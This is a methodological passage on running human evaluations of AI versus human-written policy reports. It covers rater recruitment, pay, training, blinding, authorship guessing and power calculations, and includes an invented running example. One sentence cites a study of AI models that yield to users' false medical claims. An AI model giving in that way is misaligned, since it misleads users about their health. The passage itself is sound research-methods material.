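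Researchers should next match raters to questions. Hwang and colleagues had their experts sort the questions into those within, near and outside their expertise, and discarded those outside it. Researchers should do this before anyone sees a report, or raters may choose the questions they find easiest.

Raters also have to declare conflicts of interest. A colleague of the analyst may recognize the report or want it to do well, while someone who works for or owns shares in an AI company may want the AI report to do better. The study team has interests too. At Microsoft, the author who helped develop the evaluation software did not work on the translation systems, and the systems' developers had no access to the human translations. Karpinska and colleagues found their teachers through personal contacts, which could have influenced the results, so they repeated the study with three teachers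 from a freelance site and got similar results.

Raters should be paid by the hour. Karpinska and colleagues paid crowd workers 20 cents a story, expecting them to earn at least $14 an hour. At that rate, a worker who spends 22 seconds on each story earns about $33 an hour, but one who reads as carefully as the teachers, taking about 70 seconds, earns about $10. Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, used pilot studies to make sure their fee came to at least £7.50 an hour. Experts cost more, and Hwang and colleagues paid theirs an average of $31 an hour.

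A minimum reading time discourages extreme rushing. *Style Over Substance* (2023) made workers wait 20 seconds before submitting an answer and limited each person to 20 answers. A delay doesn't ensure that anyone reads, so researchers should also record when raters open, scroll through and score each report.

Long reports make fatigue a bigger problem. Läubli, Castilho and colleagues warn that raters may improve with practice or get worse as they tire, and recommend including the order of judgments in the analysis. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) found that people have particular trouble marking detailed errors in translations, and calls for clearer guidelines, better training and less tiring procedures. Limiting how much raters do each day is a simple precaution.

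Attention checks catch raters who have stopped reading. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk scrambled the words of some translations, leaving only the beginning and end intact. One rater did badly on these, so they excluded that rater's judgments and hired a replacement. In a policy report, a recommendation that contradicts the report's own figures would work well as a check, since scrambled text would be too obvious.

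Researchers should report how many people they approached, how many refused, failed the test or dropped out, and why. If most of the busy specialists refuse, the panel may consist of people who have more free time than is typical. Toral and colleagues disclosed that one of their researchers had finished only 18 of the 49 documents. Such disclosure is rare, and 58 of the 95 summary evaluations that Steen and Markert examined did not even give the total number of raters. Researchers should also write down the rules for excluding a rater before the ratings arrive, since they could otherwise remove people whose opinions they dislike.

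### How to train them

Even the English teachers said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a consistent standard. *SEAHORSE* had each new rater practice on 20 to 30 summaries from a set of 109 with agreed ratings. Those who did well started work, and the others received feedback and scored another 10 to 20. *SEAHORSE* later removed a few raters who had passed. Trained raters agreed 93% of the time on whether a summary was comprehensible, but only 68% of the time on whether it captured the main ideas.

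It is impractical for raters to practice on 20 reports of 7,000 words each, so training for policy reports has to combine short extracts with a few full reports. Raters should score each text alone before discussing it, because the others may otherwise adopt the first speaker's score. They then compare their reasons. Finally, they each score one more report alone as a calibration test. After that, they should not discuss the reports or see each other's scores, because three raters who confer provide less evidence than three who work separately.

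Discussion produces agreement. Karpinska and colleagues had two of their teachers discuss 60 stories that the two had strongly disagreed on. The teachers first rated the stories again, and in about 20% of cases one of them rejected their own earlier rating as a lapse. After discussing the remaining differences, they had reached a consensus on 80% of the stories.

Some of this was real progress, because a teacher who had missed a reference in a story could learn about it from the other and correct the score. Other cases only needed a convention, such as whether slang counts as bad grammar when it suits the story. Conventions make scores consistent, but another pair of teachers could have chosen the opposite rule. The remaining disagreements came from differences in strictness. The study can't show how often one teacher persuaded the other and how often one gave in.

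Training can also remove disagreement that researchers should keep. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) treats differences between experts as something to investigate, not just as errors in the data. Although Hwang and colleagues' experts used the same definitions, one mostly preferred reports that were relevant and complete, while another cared much more about whether sources supported the claims. Training both to adopt one view would have increased their agreement without making either a better judge of reports.

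A calibration test that requires raters to match the group's scores makes this worse, because it removes independent thinkers along with careless readers. It is better to test whether raters find planted faults, and to accept an unusual score if the rater can point to a passage that justifies it. Researchers can also train two groups separately. If raters agree much more within their own group than with the other group, they have probably learned habits specific to their group's training. If agreement is equally high across groups, such habits are unlikely to explain it, although the rubric may still have given both groups the same blind spot.

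### The raters in the running example

The raters in the study of 40 policy questions are eight subject experts and four officials. Half the questions concern economic and energy policy and half concern health and social policy, with four experts for each half. Two experts and one official judge each pair of reports, so two people with subject knowledge can confirm a fatal error. At least one of the two experts must have classed the question as within their expertise, and neither may have classed it as outside their expertise.

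The entry test includes a flawed argument, and candidates who miss the flaw don't join the panel. There is no separate group of experts in reasoning. All raters score all six criteria, and the study also publishes separate averages for the experts and the officials. If only the officials find the AI reports accurate, they have probably overlooked errors.

Each rater judges ten pairs of AI and reference reports and two pairs of human reports. The human pairs go to people who have not judged that question before, since a rater who met the same reference report twice might guess which report was which. The notice reads:

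> We are looking for 12 people, and three reserves, to judge reports on public policy. Eight will be specialists with at least five years' experience in economic, energy, health or social policy. Four will be current or former officials who have made decisions using reports like these. You will read 26 reports of about 7,000 words each, presented in pairs, and score them on six criteria. The work takes 58 hours over four weeks, including three days of training. We pay $90 an hour, however many reports you finish. We also pay for the two-hour entry test, whether or not you pass. Please list your employers, clients and co-authors from the past five years, and any financial interest in a research institute, consultancy, publisher or technology company. We will check the list against the reports' authors. You must work alone and without AI tools. You may stop at any time, and we will pay you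 for the hours you have worked.

The notice includes questions about several kinds of company so that the one about technology doesn't reveal what the study compares. People are ineligible if they have worked with one of the analysts, if they helped write the lists of points to cover, or if they have a financial tie to an AI company.

| Day | Morning (3 hours) | Afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Study the criteria, score 12 short extracts alone, then discuss them | Score the first practice pair alone (3 hours) |
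| 2 | Discuss the first pair | Score the second practice pair alone (3 hours) |
| 3 | Discuss the second pair | Calibration test on a third pair, alone (3 hours) |
| 4 to 9 | Judge one pair | Judge another pair (3 hours) |
| 10 | Judge the last pair | Questionnaire and debriefing (1 hour) |

Raters train in two separate groups, each with two experts from each field and two officials. Every pair in the study then goes to raters from both groups, so that agreement can be compared within and between groups. The third practice pair contains eight planted faults, and raters must find five to pass. Those who fail get more practice and a second attempt, and a reserve replaces anyone who fails again.

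The three hours for each pair allow 40 minutes to read each report, 70 minutes to check claims against the sources and 30 minutes to score. The scoring form opens only after a rater has had both reports open for at least 25 minutes each. Raters work three days a week. They receive their pairs in different random orders, so the same questions don't always come up when raters are tired.

The 13th pair is an attention check from outside the study, in which one report recommends a policy that its own figures show to be the worst option. Each rater receives it on a random day between the fourth and the ninth. A rater who gives that report 4 or 5 for reasoning fails the check, and a reserve rater judges all of their pairs again. The study publishes its result both with and without the replaced scores. The 12 raters cost about $63,000, excluding the entry tests and reserve raters.

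## How should the ratings be collected, and can authorship be hidden?

In the running example, each rater spends two and a half hours reading and checking a pair of reports, then has 30 minutes to record a judgment. The conclusions researchers can draw from this judgment depend on the response format, which is the kind of answer the rater gives.

### Response formats

The times below are estimates for a report of about 20 pages, assuming 40 minutes to read it and 35 to check it, as in the running example. The estimate for marking errors assumes 200 statements to check, at two minutes each.

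| Format | What the rater does | What it measures | Time | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on a scale | Gives each report a number for each criterion | How good each report is and how far apart they are | 1½ hours per report | Some raters are stricter than others, or give nearly everything a 4 |
| Pairwise comparison with ties | Picks the better report or calls them equal | Which report is better | 2 hours 40 minutes per pair | Cautious raters call most pairs equal |
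| Pairwise comparison without ties | Has to pick one | Which way the rater leans | 2 hours 40 minutes per pair | The choice between similar reports is arbitrary |
| Ranking | Puts several reports on one question in order | The order of several writers | Over 5 hours for four reports | The rater has half forgotten the first report by the end of the fourth |
| Marking errors by severity | Marks each error as minor, major or fatal | The number and seriousness of faults | Nearly 7 hours per report | Omissions have no place in the text to mark |
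| Accept or revise | Decides whether the report could go out as it is | Whether it meets a standard | 1 hour 20 minutes per report | The result depends on each rater's own threshold |

Scales are the most common way to collect ratings. Of the 95 summary evaluations Steen and Markert surveyed, 43 used scales, 14 used pairwise comparisons and nine used rankings. They also had online raters judge five summaries of each of 100 news articles, either by scoring them from 1 to 7 or by ranking them without ties. Raters agreed more about coherence when they ranked the summaries (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.43, compared with 0.22 for scores), but more about repetition when they scored them (0.27, compared with 0.18 for rankings).

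The likely reason is that most of the summaries contained no repetition. On the scale, raters could give all of those a 7, but in a ranking they had to order equally good summaries. The same could happen with two clearly written policy reports if raters had to say which was clearer.

Ranking also took raters less time overall in that experiment. This advantage would mostly disappear with long reports, because raters spend nearly all their time reading and checking them, whichever format they use.

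Allowing ties prevents arbitrary choices, but it makes agreement figures harder to interpret because they depend on how researchers count the ties, as they did for Hwang and colleagues' experts.

Asking raters to accept or revise a report is closest to what happens in an office. In *Conceptual proposal for LLM-generated FDG PET/CT follow-up reports in melanoma*, Bosbach, Heide and colleagues (2026) asked six specialists to imagine they were the senior doctor signing off a scan report. The specialists answered yes-or-no questions about the findings, conclusions and language, and about whether the text would save time. The researchers avoided a longer scale because readers may interpret its middle steps differently.

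The specialists still disagreed a good deal. Their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.165 among the three internal readers and 0.371 among the three external ones. For reports written by doctors, the internal readers answered yes 70% of the time and the external readers 86%. Strict and lenient readers therefore differ even on a yes-or-no question, and the answers don't show whether a report marked "no" was nearly good enough or hopeless.

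Marking errors gives the most detailed evidence, and it works better for judging accuracy than for judging reasoning. An analyst can correct a wrong battery price in one place, but a weak argument may run through a whole chapter, and raters may count it as one error or ten. Raters would also need a separate list for omissions.

The running example mainly uses scores, because a non-inferiority margin of half a point requires a measured difference in scores. After scoring both reports, the rater says which is better, with ties allowed, and whether each could go to the official without further work. These two answers take only a few minutes once the rater has read the reports. Each format needs its own statistical analysis.

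### Reading order and written reasons

The order in which a rater reads two reports can change the scores. For example, a rater comparing two reports on battery subsidies may have to learn how the industry works from the first. The second is then easier to follow, but it may also seem repetitive.

Counterbalancing means having raters read the AI report first as often as the human-written one. Suppose raters give whichever report they read first an extra 0.2 points. If everyone read the AI report first, it would seem 0.2 points better than an equally good human-written report. In the running example, each rater reads the AI report first in five of their ten pairs, so the extra points cancel out across the 120 judgments. Each pair has three raters, so the extra points can't cancel out within a pair. In half the pairs, two raters read the AI report first, and in the other half, one does.

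Counterbalancing also lets researchers measure the effect of reading order. If the AI reports score 0.1 points below the human-written ones when raters read them first and 0.5 points below when raters read them second, the average gap is 0.3 points, and reading order shifts it by 0.2 points in either direction.

This calculation assumes that being read first affects both reports' scores equally, which may be false. A rater who has just read the analyst's chapter on retaliation by trading partners will notice that the AI report has none, but a rater who starts with the AI report may not. Raters in the running example therefore can't score either report until they have read both.

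Raters' judgments can also change as they work through a series. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) collected 2,318 judgments of news articles from 1,054 people and found that accuracy fell after about 30 in a row, which the paper attributes to fatigue. Participants averaged about two judgments each, so this finding must come from the few who made many more. The running example guards against such changes by using different random orders, and Bosbach and colleagues did the same within each case.

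Raters should give a written reason after each judgment. This takes time, but it shows that the rater has read the report and lets researchers see why two raters disagree. If one rater gives the battery report a 2 for reasoning because it "ignores the cost of imports", anyone can check whether it does. A reason such as "sounds like a chatbot" would suggest that the rater was judging the author. The stated reason may not be what led to the rating, though, because people may justify an impression after the fact.

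### Removing the obvious clues

Blinding matters because raters may favor or punish a report for its author. Researchers can remove the obvious clues in four steps:

1. Set the same length limit for both writers before they start, because shortening a finished report removes content.
2. Put both reports into a common template, with the same fonts, headings and bullet points.
3. Remove names, institutions, acknowledgments and phrases such as "our earlier study", clear the file's properties, and label the report with a random number.
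4. Convert all citations to one style without adding or correcting any.

*The role of large language models in the writing of surgical reviews* followed most of these steps. Ten AI tools and four trainee surgeons received the same prompt, which specified the citation style, and the same limit of three pages or 1,500 words. The researchers saved every text in the same file format under a random number, and the three surgeons who rated the texts did not know how many of them AI had written. Bosbach and colleagues even changed Claude's round bullet points to hyphens.

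Removing a paper's original formatting doesn't hide its authorship from a rater who already knows the text. *Towards a Medical AI Scientist* (2026) stripped the original fonts and layouts from 15 human-written conference papers before ten experts compared them with five AI papers. But it had given priority to highly cited papers, which experts in the same field may well have read. The running example avoids this problem by using unpublished reports.

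Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026), in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, standardized their texts more strictly. Human researchers and three AI models wrote one-page proposals for eight research projects, using the same four headings and fewer than 300 words on methods. ChatGPT then corrected the typos and grammar in the human proposals. Four physicists still identified 79% of the AI proposals and 72% of the human ones. Their individual accuracy ranged from 59% to 88%.

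The reviewers suspected AI when a proposal looked "too clean", fell into five neat steps, cited nothing or set an unrealistic timeline. They suspected a human when it cited the author's own work, used odd jargon such as "donuts", or said "we". Some of these clues are harmless and easy to remove, but an unrealistic timeline is a fault that reviewers should penalize, and removing it would improve the proposal.

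Giving AI and human texts the same structure can even make the AI text easier to recognize. In *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026), Claude wrote 60 introductions to research articles, 30 from a basic prompt and 30 from instructions based on CARS, a standard description of how researchers organize their introductions. A reader who had studied a summary of typical differences between human and AI introductions identified 24 of the basic-prompt introductions as AI-written and all 30 of the CARS-based ones.

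### Does blinding hold?

Most people can't reliably tell AI text from human text. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies of text, images and voices from 2025 and 2026. Only two of the 24 results for text were significantly above the 50% expected from guessing. In the study whose texts were closest in length to a policy report, 20 surgeons correctly identified the authorship of 2,500-word manuscripts 54% of the time.

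The review probably underestimates how well small groups of skilled readers can identify AI writing, because Ramos used the number of raters as the sample size. In one study, two raters identified AI-written application essays with 97% and 99% accuracy, yet by his method these results don't differ significantly from guessing. Another study suggests that a warning improves accuracy, since people identified their conversation partner correctly 85% of the time if they knew beforehand that it might be an AI chatbot, and 52% of the time otherwise.

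*Can AI write reports like a radiologist?* (Zanardo, Albano and colleagues, 2026) tested blinding on reports of lumbar spine MRI scans. Five doctors read 104 reports by radiologists and 21 by GPT-4o, all in the same template. They knew that some were by AI but not how many. Always answering "human" would have been right 83.2% of the time, so balanced accuracy is more useful here than plain accuracy. It averages the shares of AI and human reports that a rater identifies correctly, and guessing gives about 50% whatever the mix. The last column is calculated from the study's figures.

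| Rater | AI reports identified | Human reports identified | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 66.7% | 92.3% | 88.0% | 79.5% |
| Resident 1 | 14.3% | 76.0% | 65.6% | 45.1% |
| Resident 2 | 66.7% | 100% | 94.4% | 83.3% |
| General practitioner | 81.0% | 62.5% | 65.6% | 71.7% |
| Orthopedic surgeon | 90.5% | 76.0% | 78.4% | 83.2% |

Blinding therefore failed for four of the five raters. Resident 1 and the general practitioner had the same accuracy, but only the general practitioner could tell the two kinds of report apart. The two doctors from outside radiology identified the most AI reports, so the figures don't support Zanardo and colleagues' conclusion that non-specialists in particular mistook AI reports for human ones. Those two doctors more often made the opposite mistake and took radiologists' reports for AI. The radiologist on the panel had helped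 devise the clinical scenarios for the AI reports, which may have made some of those reports recognizable.

The raters scored the radiologists' reports higher on everything except the description of the scanning technique. Resident 1's answers suggest that the AI reports scored lower for some reason other than being recognized. This rater took 18 of the 21 AI reports for human work and still gave them a median of 2 out of 5 for their findings, compared with 5 for the radiologists' reports. The comparison would have been fairer if both had reported on the same cases, but GPT-4o worked from written scenarios and the radiologists from real patients' scans.

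Bosbach and colleagues gave all writers the same material, and their blinding seems to have held. Three residents, GPT-4o and Claude wrote follow-up reports on three melanoma patients from a template, the patient's previous report and a list of changes, producing 27 reports, 18 of them by AI. When human readers tried to tell the AI reports from the human ones, their balanced accuracy was only 0.343 in the internal group and 0.370 in the external group. The two AI models also served as readers. Claude scored 0.417, and GPT-4o scored 0.500 by labelling every report AI-written.

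The human readers' figures look worse than guessing because readers could also answer that both a human and an AI were possible, which the researchers counted as a miss. The internal readers gave that answer 47% of the time and the external readers 28%. When they chose either human or AI, the internal readers were right in about 26 of 43 answers and the external readers in about 30 of 58. This is little evidence that readers could tell the difference, but three cases are too few to rule it out.

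Policy reports leave their writers far more choices than scan reports do, so they probably contain more clues to authorship. Raters who know AI writing well will find them. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), freelancers read 300 articles of less than 1,000 words. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and AI models wrote the other half from the same headlines. Four people who rarely or never used AI for writing did little better than guessing on the first 60 articles, labelling 57% of the AI articles and 52% of the human ones as AI-written.

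Five people who often used AI for writing read all 300 texts, and their majority vote was wrong about only one. One of the five had stood out in a first trial, so the researchers recruited four more with similar backgrounds. They most often mentioned word choice, followed by sentence structure, grammar and originality. One noticed that GPT-4o kept naming people Emily or Sarah.

The models in that study are old, and the clues have surely changed. But frequent users learn the writing patterns of new models too, and many policy experts now use AI at work. In the running example, at least some of the 12 raters will probably recognize the AI reports.

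### Rewriting both reports in one style

If style reveals the author, researchers could have both reports rewritten in the same style. But style is part of a report's quality. An official benefits from a clearly organized battery report, and rewriting a muddled one would give its author credit for the rewriter's work. Rewriting can also change the analysis, for example by weakening a forecast from "will probably fall" to "may fall".

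Rewriting only the AI report is unlikely to hide its author. Russell and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase its own articles, and the majority vote of their five frequent users still identified all of them. The researchers then gave another model, o1-pro, a guide to the clues these readers had listed and told it to avoid them. One reader missed all 30 resulting articles, but the majority vote was again right every time. Rewriting both reports may work better, since they only have to resemble each other. King and Worthington restyled human peer reviews in this way, but only an AI judge scored the results.

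The running example tests the idea on eight of its 40 pairs. An AI model from another company rewrites both reports, with instructions to keep every fact, source, argument and expression of confidence. A subject expert compares the versions and restores anything that has changed in meaning. Six new raters then judge all eight pairs, four in the original wording and four rewritten, so that each version of a pair gets three ratings. Here are some invented results:

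| Criterion | Analyst, original | AI, original | Analyst, rewritten | AI, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 4.0 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Clarity | 3.4 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 4.0 |

After the rewriting, the AI's lead on clarity shrinks from 0.8 points to 0.1, so most of it came from the wording. That lead still counts, because officials would receive the original wording. The gap in reasoning stays at 0.4, which suggests that style did not influence those scores. If that gap had disappeared, either the raters had reacted to style or the rewriting had damaged the analyst's argument, and the expert would have to check the argument for damage.

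Raters also guess who wrote the rewritten reports. If they guess as accurately as they do for the originals, rewriting has not hidden authorship. With only eight pairs, the test can detect a large effect of style but not a small one, so the main study uses the original wording.

### Asking raters to guess

Blinding often fails, so researchers should check whether it worked. The simplest way is to ask raters who they think wrote each report and how sure they are. *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* has a good example of such a question, with five answers ranging from "sure it is human" through "cannot decide" to "sure it is AI". Readers must also say whether they based their decision on the structure of the argument, the writing style or a guess.

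In the physics study, Liu and colleagues asked reviewers to guess whether a human or an AI wrote each proposal before scoring it, so a suspicion could have influenced the score. Having an AI reviewer score first and guess later made no significant difference, but people may react differently. Earlier guesses can also influence later ones. One physicist guessed "AI" only because they had "already selected two humans".

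Asking raters who wrote a report, even after they have scored it, reveals that some reports may be by AI, and they will look for signs of it in the next pair. It is better to wait until raters have scored every report before asking about authorship, and to let them reread the texts when they answer.

Researchers should first calculate the balanced accuracy for each rater and report separately how often raters couldn't decide. They can then compare the scores of reports that raters took for human and for AI work. Suppose that raters guess correctly 70% of the time and give these average scores:

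| Actual author | Rater guessed human | Rater guessed AI | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 3.9 | 3.4 | 3.75 |
| AI system | 3.8 | 3.3 | 3.45 |

The AI reports score 0.3 points lower than the human-written ones overall, but only 0.1 lower when raters made the same guess about who wrote them. Raters may take off half a point when they suspect AI, which would make most of the gap prejudice. But they may instead guess "AI" because a report is weak, in which case the gap may be real. We can't tell which from these scores, because the raters chose their own guesses.

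The written reasons may help, since a rater who marks a report down for a false figure has a good reason, whatever they believe about its author. Raters' confidence in their guesses about authorship is also useful. It shows how strongly they believe a guess rather than whether they are right, but a wrong guess can bias a score as much as a correct one. Russell and colleagues' four inexperienced readers averaged 4.03 out of 5 for confidence, nearly as high as the frequent users' 4.39 on the same articles.

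Researchers should report the main result for all raters, and then separately for judgments in which the rater was unsure or wrong about who wrote the report. This is more informative than discarding the raters who guessed correctly, because those raters may have recognized the AI reports by their faults, and the ones who remain could be the least attentive.

### Telling readers who wrote the text

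To measure the effect of a belief about authorship, researchers have to assign that belief at random. *Man vs. machine* (Keenan, Karachiwalla and colleagues, 2026), a study mainly by researchers at the International Food Policy Research Institute, did this with blogs about food policy research. Its 366 participants came from 11 countries in Africa and Asia, and more than 80% had at least a master's degree.

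Each participant read one blog about a published paper, written by a researcher or by GPT-4. With it came a statement that a team of researchers had written the blog or had used AI to generate it. The experimenters chose the blog and the statement independently and at random, so the statement was false in half the combinations. Participants learned the truth afterwards.

An earlier version of the paper, *Man vs. Machine* (Keenan, Koo and colleagues, 2024), gives the effects on a quality scale from 0 to 4. They imply roughly these averages:

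| Actual author | Readers told that researchers wrote it | Readers told that AI generated it |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 2.97 | 2.91 |
| GPT-4 | 2.77 | 2.91 |

A quality effect is the difference in score between two texts with the same authorship statement. The AI text scored 0.20 points lower than the human text when readers believed that researchers had written the blog, and about the same when they believed that AI had generated it. A disclosure effect is the difference in score when the same text carries a different authorship statement. Mentioning AI lowered the human text's score by about 0.07 points and raised the AI text's score by 0.14.

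The 0.20-point deficit is the best supported of these effects. The apparent benefit of disclosure for AI texts could be due to chance, since the two statements changed the gap between the texts by an estimated 0.205 points, with a standard error of 0.134. The 2026 version used a revised quality measure and estimated the deficit of the AI blogs at 5–6%. Most of its main results were significant only at the 10% level, not the usual 5%. Neither the actual nor the stated author significantly affected whether participants intended to share the blog, reread it or look up the research.

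Keenan and colleagues suggest that readers dislike uncertainty about who wrote a text, and that an honest statement removes that uncertainty. Readers may instead have responded to the statement's assurance that the researchers had reviewed and edited the content and took full responsibility for it. They may also have expected less of an AI text and judged it more leniently.

The experiment used short blog posts by a 2023 model, so its numbers don't carry over to long policy reports. Its design does show that researchers have to choose which comparison they want. They should compare reports under the same label, or none, to find out whether the AI text is as good as the human text. If they want to know how officials would receive AI reports in practice, they should label both kinds truthfully, which in this experiment means comparing 2.91 with 2.97.

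### Collecting the ratings in the running example

Raters in the main study get no information about authorship, because the study's claim is about the reports themselves. An assistant who takes no part in the analysis prepares all the reports, including the second analysts', in the four steps described above. The assistant also corrects spelling in both kinds of report but does not change the sentences or the order of the argument. Both writers must keep their reports between 6,500 and 7,500 words.

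For the pair on battery subsidies, a rater fills in this form:

| Part | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Six criteria, for each report | A score from 1 to 5 | One sentence that names a passage or an omission |
| Fatal errors | None, or a description | The source that shows the error |
| Each report overall | A score from 1 to 5 | None |
| Preference | Report A, report B or equal | Two or three sentences |
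| Use | Accept or revise, for each report | The most important change needed |

Raters learn only in the last session that some reports may be by AI. They then reopen the 24 reports from their ten main pairs and two human pairs, and spend about 90 seconds on each. For each report, they rate on the five-point scale whether AI or a person wrote it, give the basis for their answer, and say whether they recognized the report or its writer. They judge each report separately because neither report in a human pair is by AI.

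Afterwards, the raters say how often they use AI for writing. The study team then explains what the study compared and why the raters weren't told earlier, and any rater may withdraw their ratings.

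## How many reports and raters are needed, and how should the ratings be analysed?

Even trained raters can score the same report very differently. Marcoci and colleagues (2019) measured this with 15 people who had experience of marking essays. They spent two hours teaching the raters to use the US intelligence community's rating scale, which is based on ICD 203. The raters practiced on sample reports and argued about the criteria until they agreed on how to apply them. Each rater then worked alone to score the same 64 reports on four invented intelligence problems, in random order.

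The ICC for the total score was 0.366 for a single rater, 0.608 for the average of three raters and 0.897 for the average of all fifteen. By a common convention, values below 0.40 are poor and values from 0.60 to 0.74 are good. Marcoci and colleagues therefore advise using at least three raters per report. They expect real intelligence problems to be harder to rate than their invented ones.

### How averaging makes scores more reliable

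Two scores can differ because one report is better, because one rater is stricter, or because a rater cares about something that the others ignore. The ICC is the share of the variance that comes from the reports. If the ICC is 0.366 and the total variance is 100, the reports account for 36.6 and the raters for 63.4. Averaging three raters' scores leaves the report variance at 36.6 and divides the rater variance by three, to 21.1, which raises the reports' share to 36.6 out of 57.7, or about 0.63.

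The Spearman-Brown formula does the same calculation for any number of raters, k, where r is the reliability of one rater:

reliability of the average = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

| Raters | Formula, with r = 0.366 | Observed by Marcoci and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.498 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.608 |
| 6 | 0.78 | 0.768 |
| 15 | 0.90 | 0.897 |

The observed figures for small groups are averages over every possible group of that size. They are slightly below the formula's values because some groups agreed much better than others, and poor agreement lowers reliability more than good agreement raises it. At 15, the two figures are algebraically the same for this type of ICC, so their match is not evidence for the formula.

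Improving the criteria can raise reliability about as much as adding raters. When Marcoci and colleagues left out the criterion on visual information, the ICC for three raters rose from 0.608 to 0.759, almost the figure for six raters using the full scale. The raters had disagreed so much about visuals that the criterion added mostly noise to the total. But disagreement alone is a poor reason to drop a criterion, because raters may also disagree about reasoning, which a comparison of policy reports must assess.

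An ICC also depends on how much the reports differ in quality. Those in the experiment differed widely, with other participants' scores for 40 of them ranging from 10 to 85 out of 100. If all the reports in the running example are competent, equally careful raters will produce a lower ICC because the reports differ less. A high ICC does not mean that the scores are right, since fifteen raters can all miss the same errors.

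Researchers can also use the formula to calculate how many raters they need for a target reliability. *PainterBench* (2026), a creativity test in which AI models make drawings, set a target of at least 0.75, which requires 3(1 − r)/r raters, rounded up. It planned to estimate r from a pilot with 30 drawings. Marcoci and colleagues' r of 0.366 would require six raters.

Six raters per report would double the reading in the running example, but the study only needs a reliable average over 40 questions, which is easier to get than a reliable score for each report. Steen and Markert found that raters had low agreement about individual news summaries. But when they repeatedly split the judgments into two halves with no raters or articles in common, the average scores of the five sources of summaries correlated at 0.91 to 0.98 between the halves. Some of those sources were clearly better than others,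 though, and a small difference between an AI system and a group of analysts would be harder to detect.

### Why 120 judgments are not 120 observations

The three raters who judge the battery pair read the same two reports. If the AI system happened to overlook retaliation by trading partners, all three may mark its report down, and the study will count one chance omission three times. If the three raters of each pair always agreed, 120 judgments would give only as much information as 40. The same caution applies to King and Worthington's 30 editor judgments, which covered only ten pairs.

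Suppose that raters really prefer the AI report 65% of the time, and the study wants to distinguish this from an even split. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real. For independent judgments, the approximate number needed is:

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.65 × 0.35)) / 0.15]² ≈ 85

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power. The 0.5 and the square root are the standard deviations of a single choice when the true share is 50% and 65% respectively, and 0.15 is the gap between those shares.

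The calculation must also allow for several raters judging the same pair. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), which studies AI models that yield to users' false medical claims, uses the standard correction, called the design effect. It equals 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of judgments in a group and ρ is the correlation between them. With three raters per pair and a correlation of 0.4, the design effect is 1.8, so three judgments are worth 3/1.8, or 1.67, independent ones. The 40 pairs are then worth about 67 independent judgments, and reaching 85 takes about 51 pairs. With 40 pairs, the power is about 70%, whereas treating all 120 judgments as independent would give 92%.

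These figures are approximate and depend most on the correlation between judgments of the same pair. At 0.2, 40 pairs would be just enough, while at 0.6 the study would need 63. The calculation assumes that nobody declares a tie, and it ignores that each rater judges ten pairs. If each rater's judgments correlate with each other at only 0.05, the 120 judgments provide as much information as about 53 independent ones, and the power drops to 60%.

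Many earlier studies were too small by this kind of calculation. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) simulated typical studies in which people rate computer-written text, and concluded that many were underpowered. Liu and colleagues found that a study with 100 news articles had about a 20% chance of detecting a small difference between two summarization systems, and a study with 500 had only about a 50% chance. Studies of summaries at the time typically used 50 to 100 articles.

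### More questions or more raters?

Adding raters to the same pairs soon adds little evidence. With a correlation of 0.4, even an unlimited number of raters would give only as much evidence per pair as 2.5 independent judgments. A new question adds more evidence than another rater does, but it also requires a new reference report, which takes an analyst 40 hours, while a judgment takes a rater three hours. The table shows what it would take to reach 85 independent judgments, excluding training and the preparation of source packets.

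| Raters per pair | Each pair is worth | Pairs needed | Judgments | Hours of writing and judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 85 | 85 | 3,655 |
| 2 | 1.43 | 60 | 120 | 2,760 |
| 3 | 1.67 | 51 | 153 | 2,499 |
| 4 | 1.82 | 47 | 188 | 2,444 |
| 5 | 1.92 | 45 | 225 | 2,475 |
| 9 | 2.14 | 40 | 360 | 2,680 |

Using one rater per pair requires the fewest judgments but the most hours, because the study has to commission so many reports. The total hours are about the same for three, four or five raters per pair. If the reference reports already existed, one rater per pair would take the fewest hours.

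This helps explain why published advice conflicts. Steen and Markert recommend one judgment per summary, because they hold the number of judgments fixed and the news articles cost them nothing. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* recommends more raters per text, but it compares three raters with ten on the same texts, so the larger panel also supplies more judgments. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, report that researchers often need more than ten raters per item. Their simulations used tasks such as labeling comments as toxic, and tested how well AI models reproduced human opinion. In these simulations, more items helped when the aim was to match the majority's verdict, and more raters helped when it was to capture the range of opinion. The running example is closer to the first case, because it concerns an average. Its three raters are too few to show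 how widely officials would differ over the battery report.

### What happens when the analysis ignores the raters

If two members of a three-person panel like AI prose, their taste will affect the ratings of every pair, and using a hundred pairs will make the result look more certain without reducing this bias.

Steen and Markert measured how often this produces a false result. They simulated studies with 100 articles and three judgments per summary, using the variation between raters and articles found in their own data, but made all the systems equally good. A test at the 5% level should therefore find a difference in 5% of studies. When the same three raters judged everything, ordinary tests found a difference in about 40% of studies. Even with 60 raters, the rate was about three percentage points too high. They also surveyed 95 real evaluations, of which 34 used one of two tests that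 assume independent judgments and 47 reported no statistical test.

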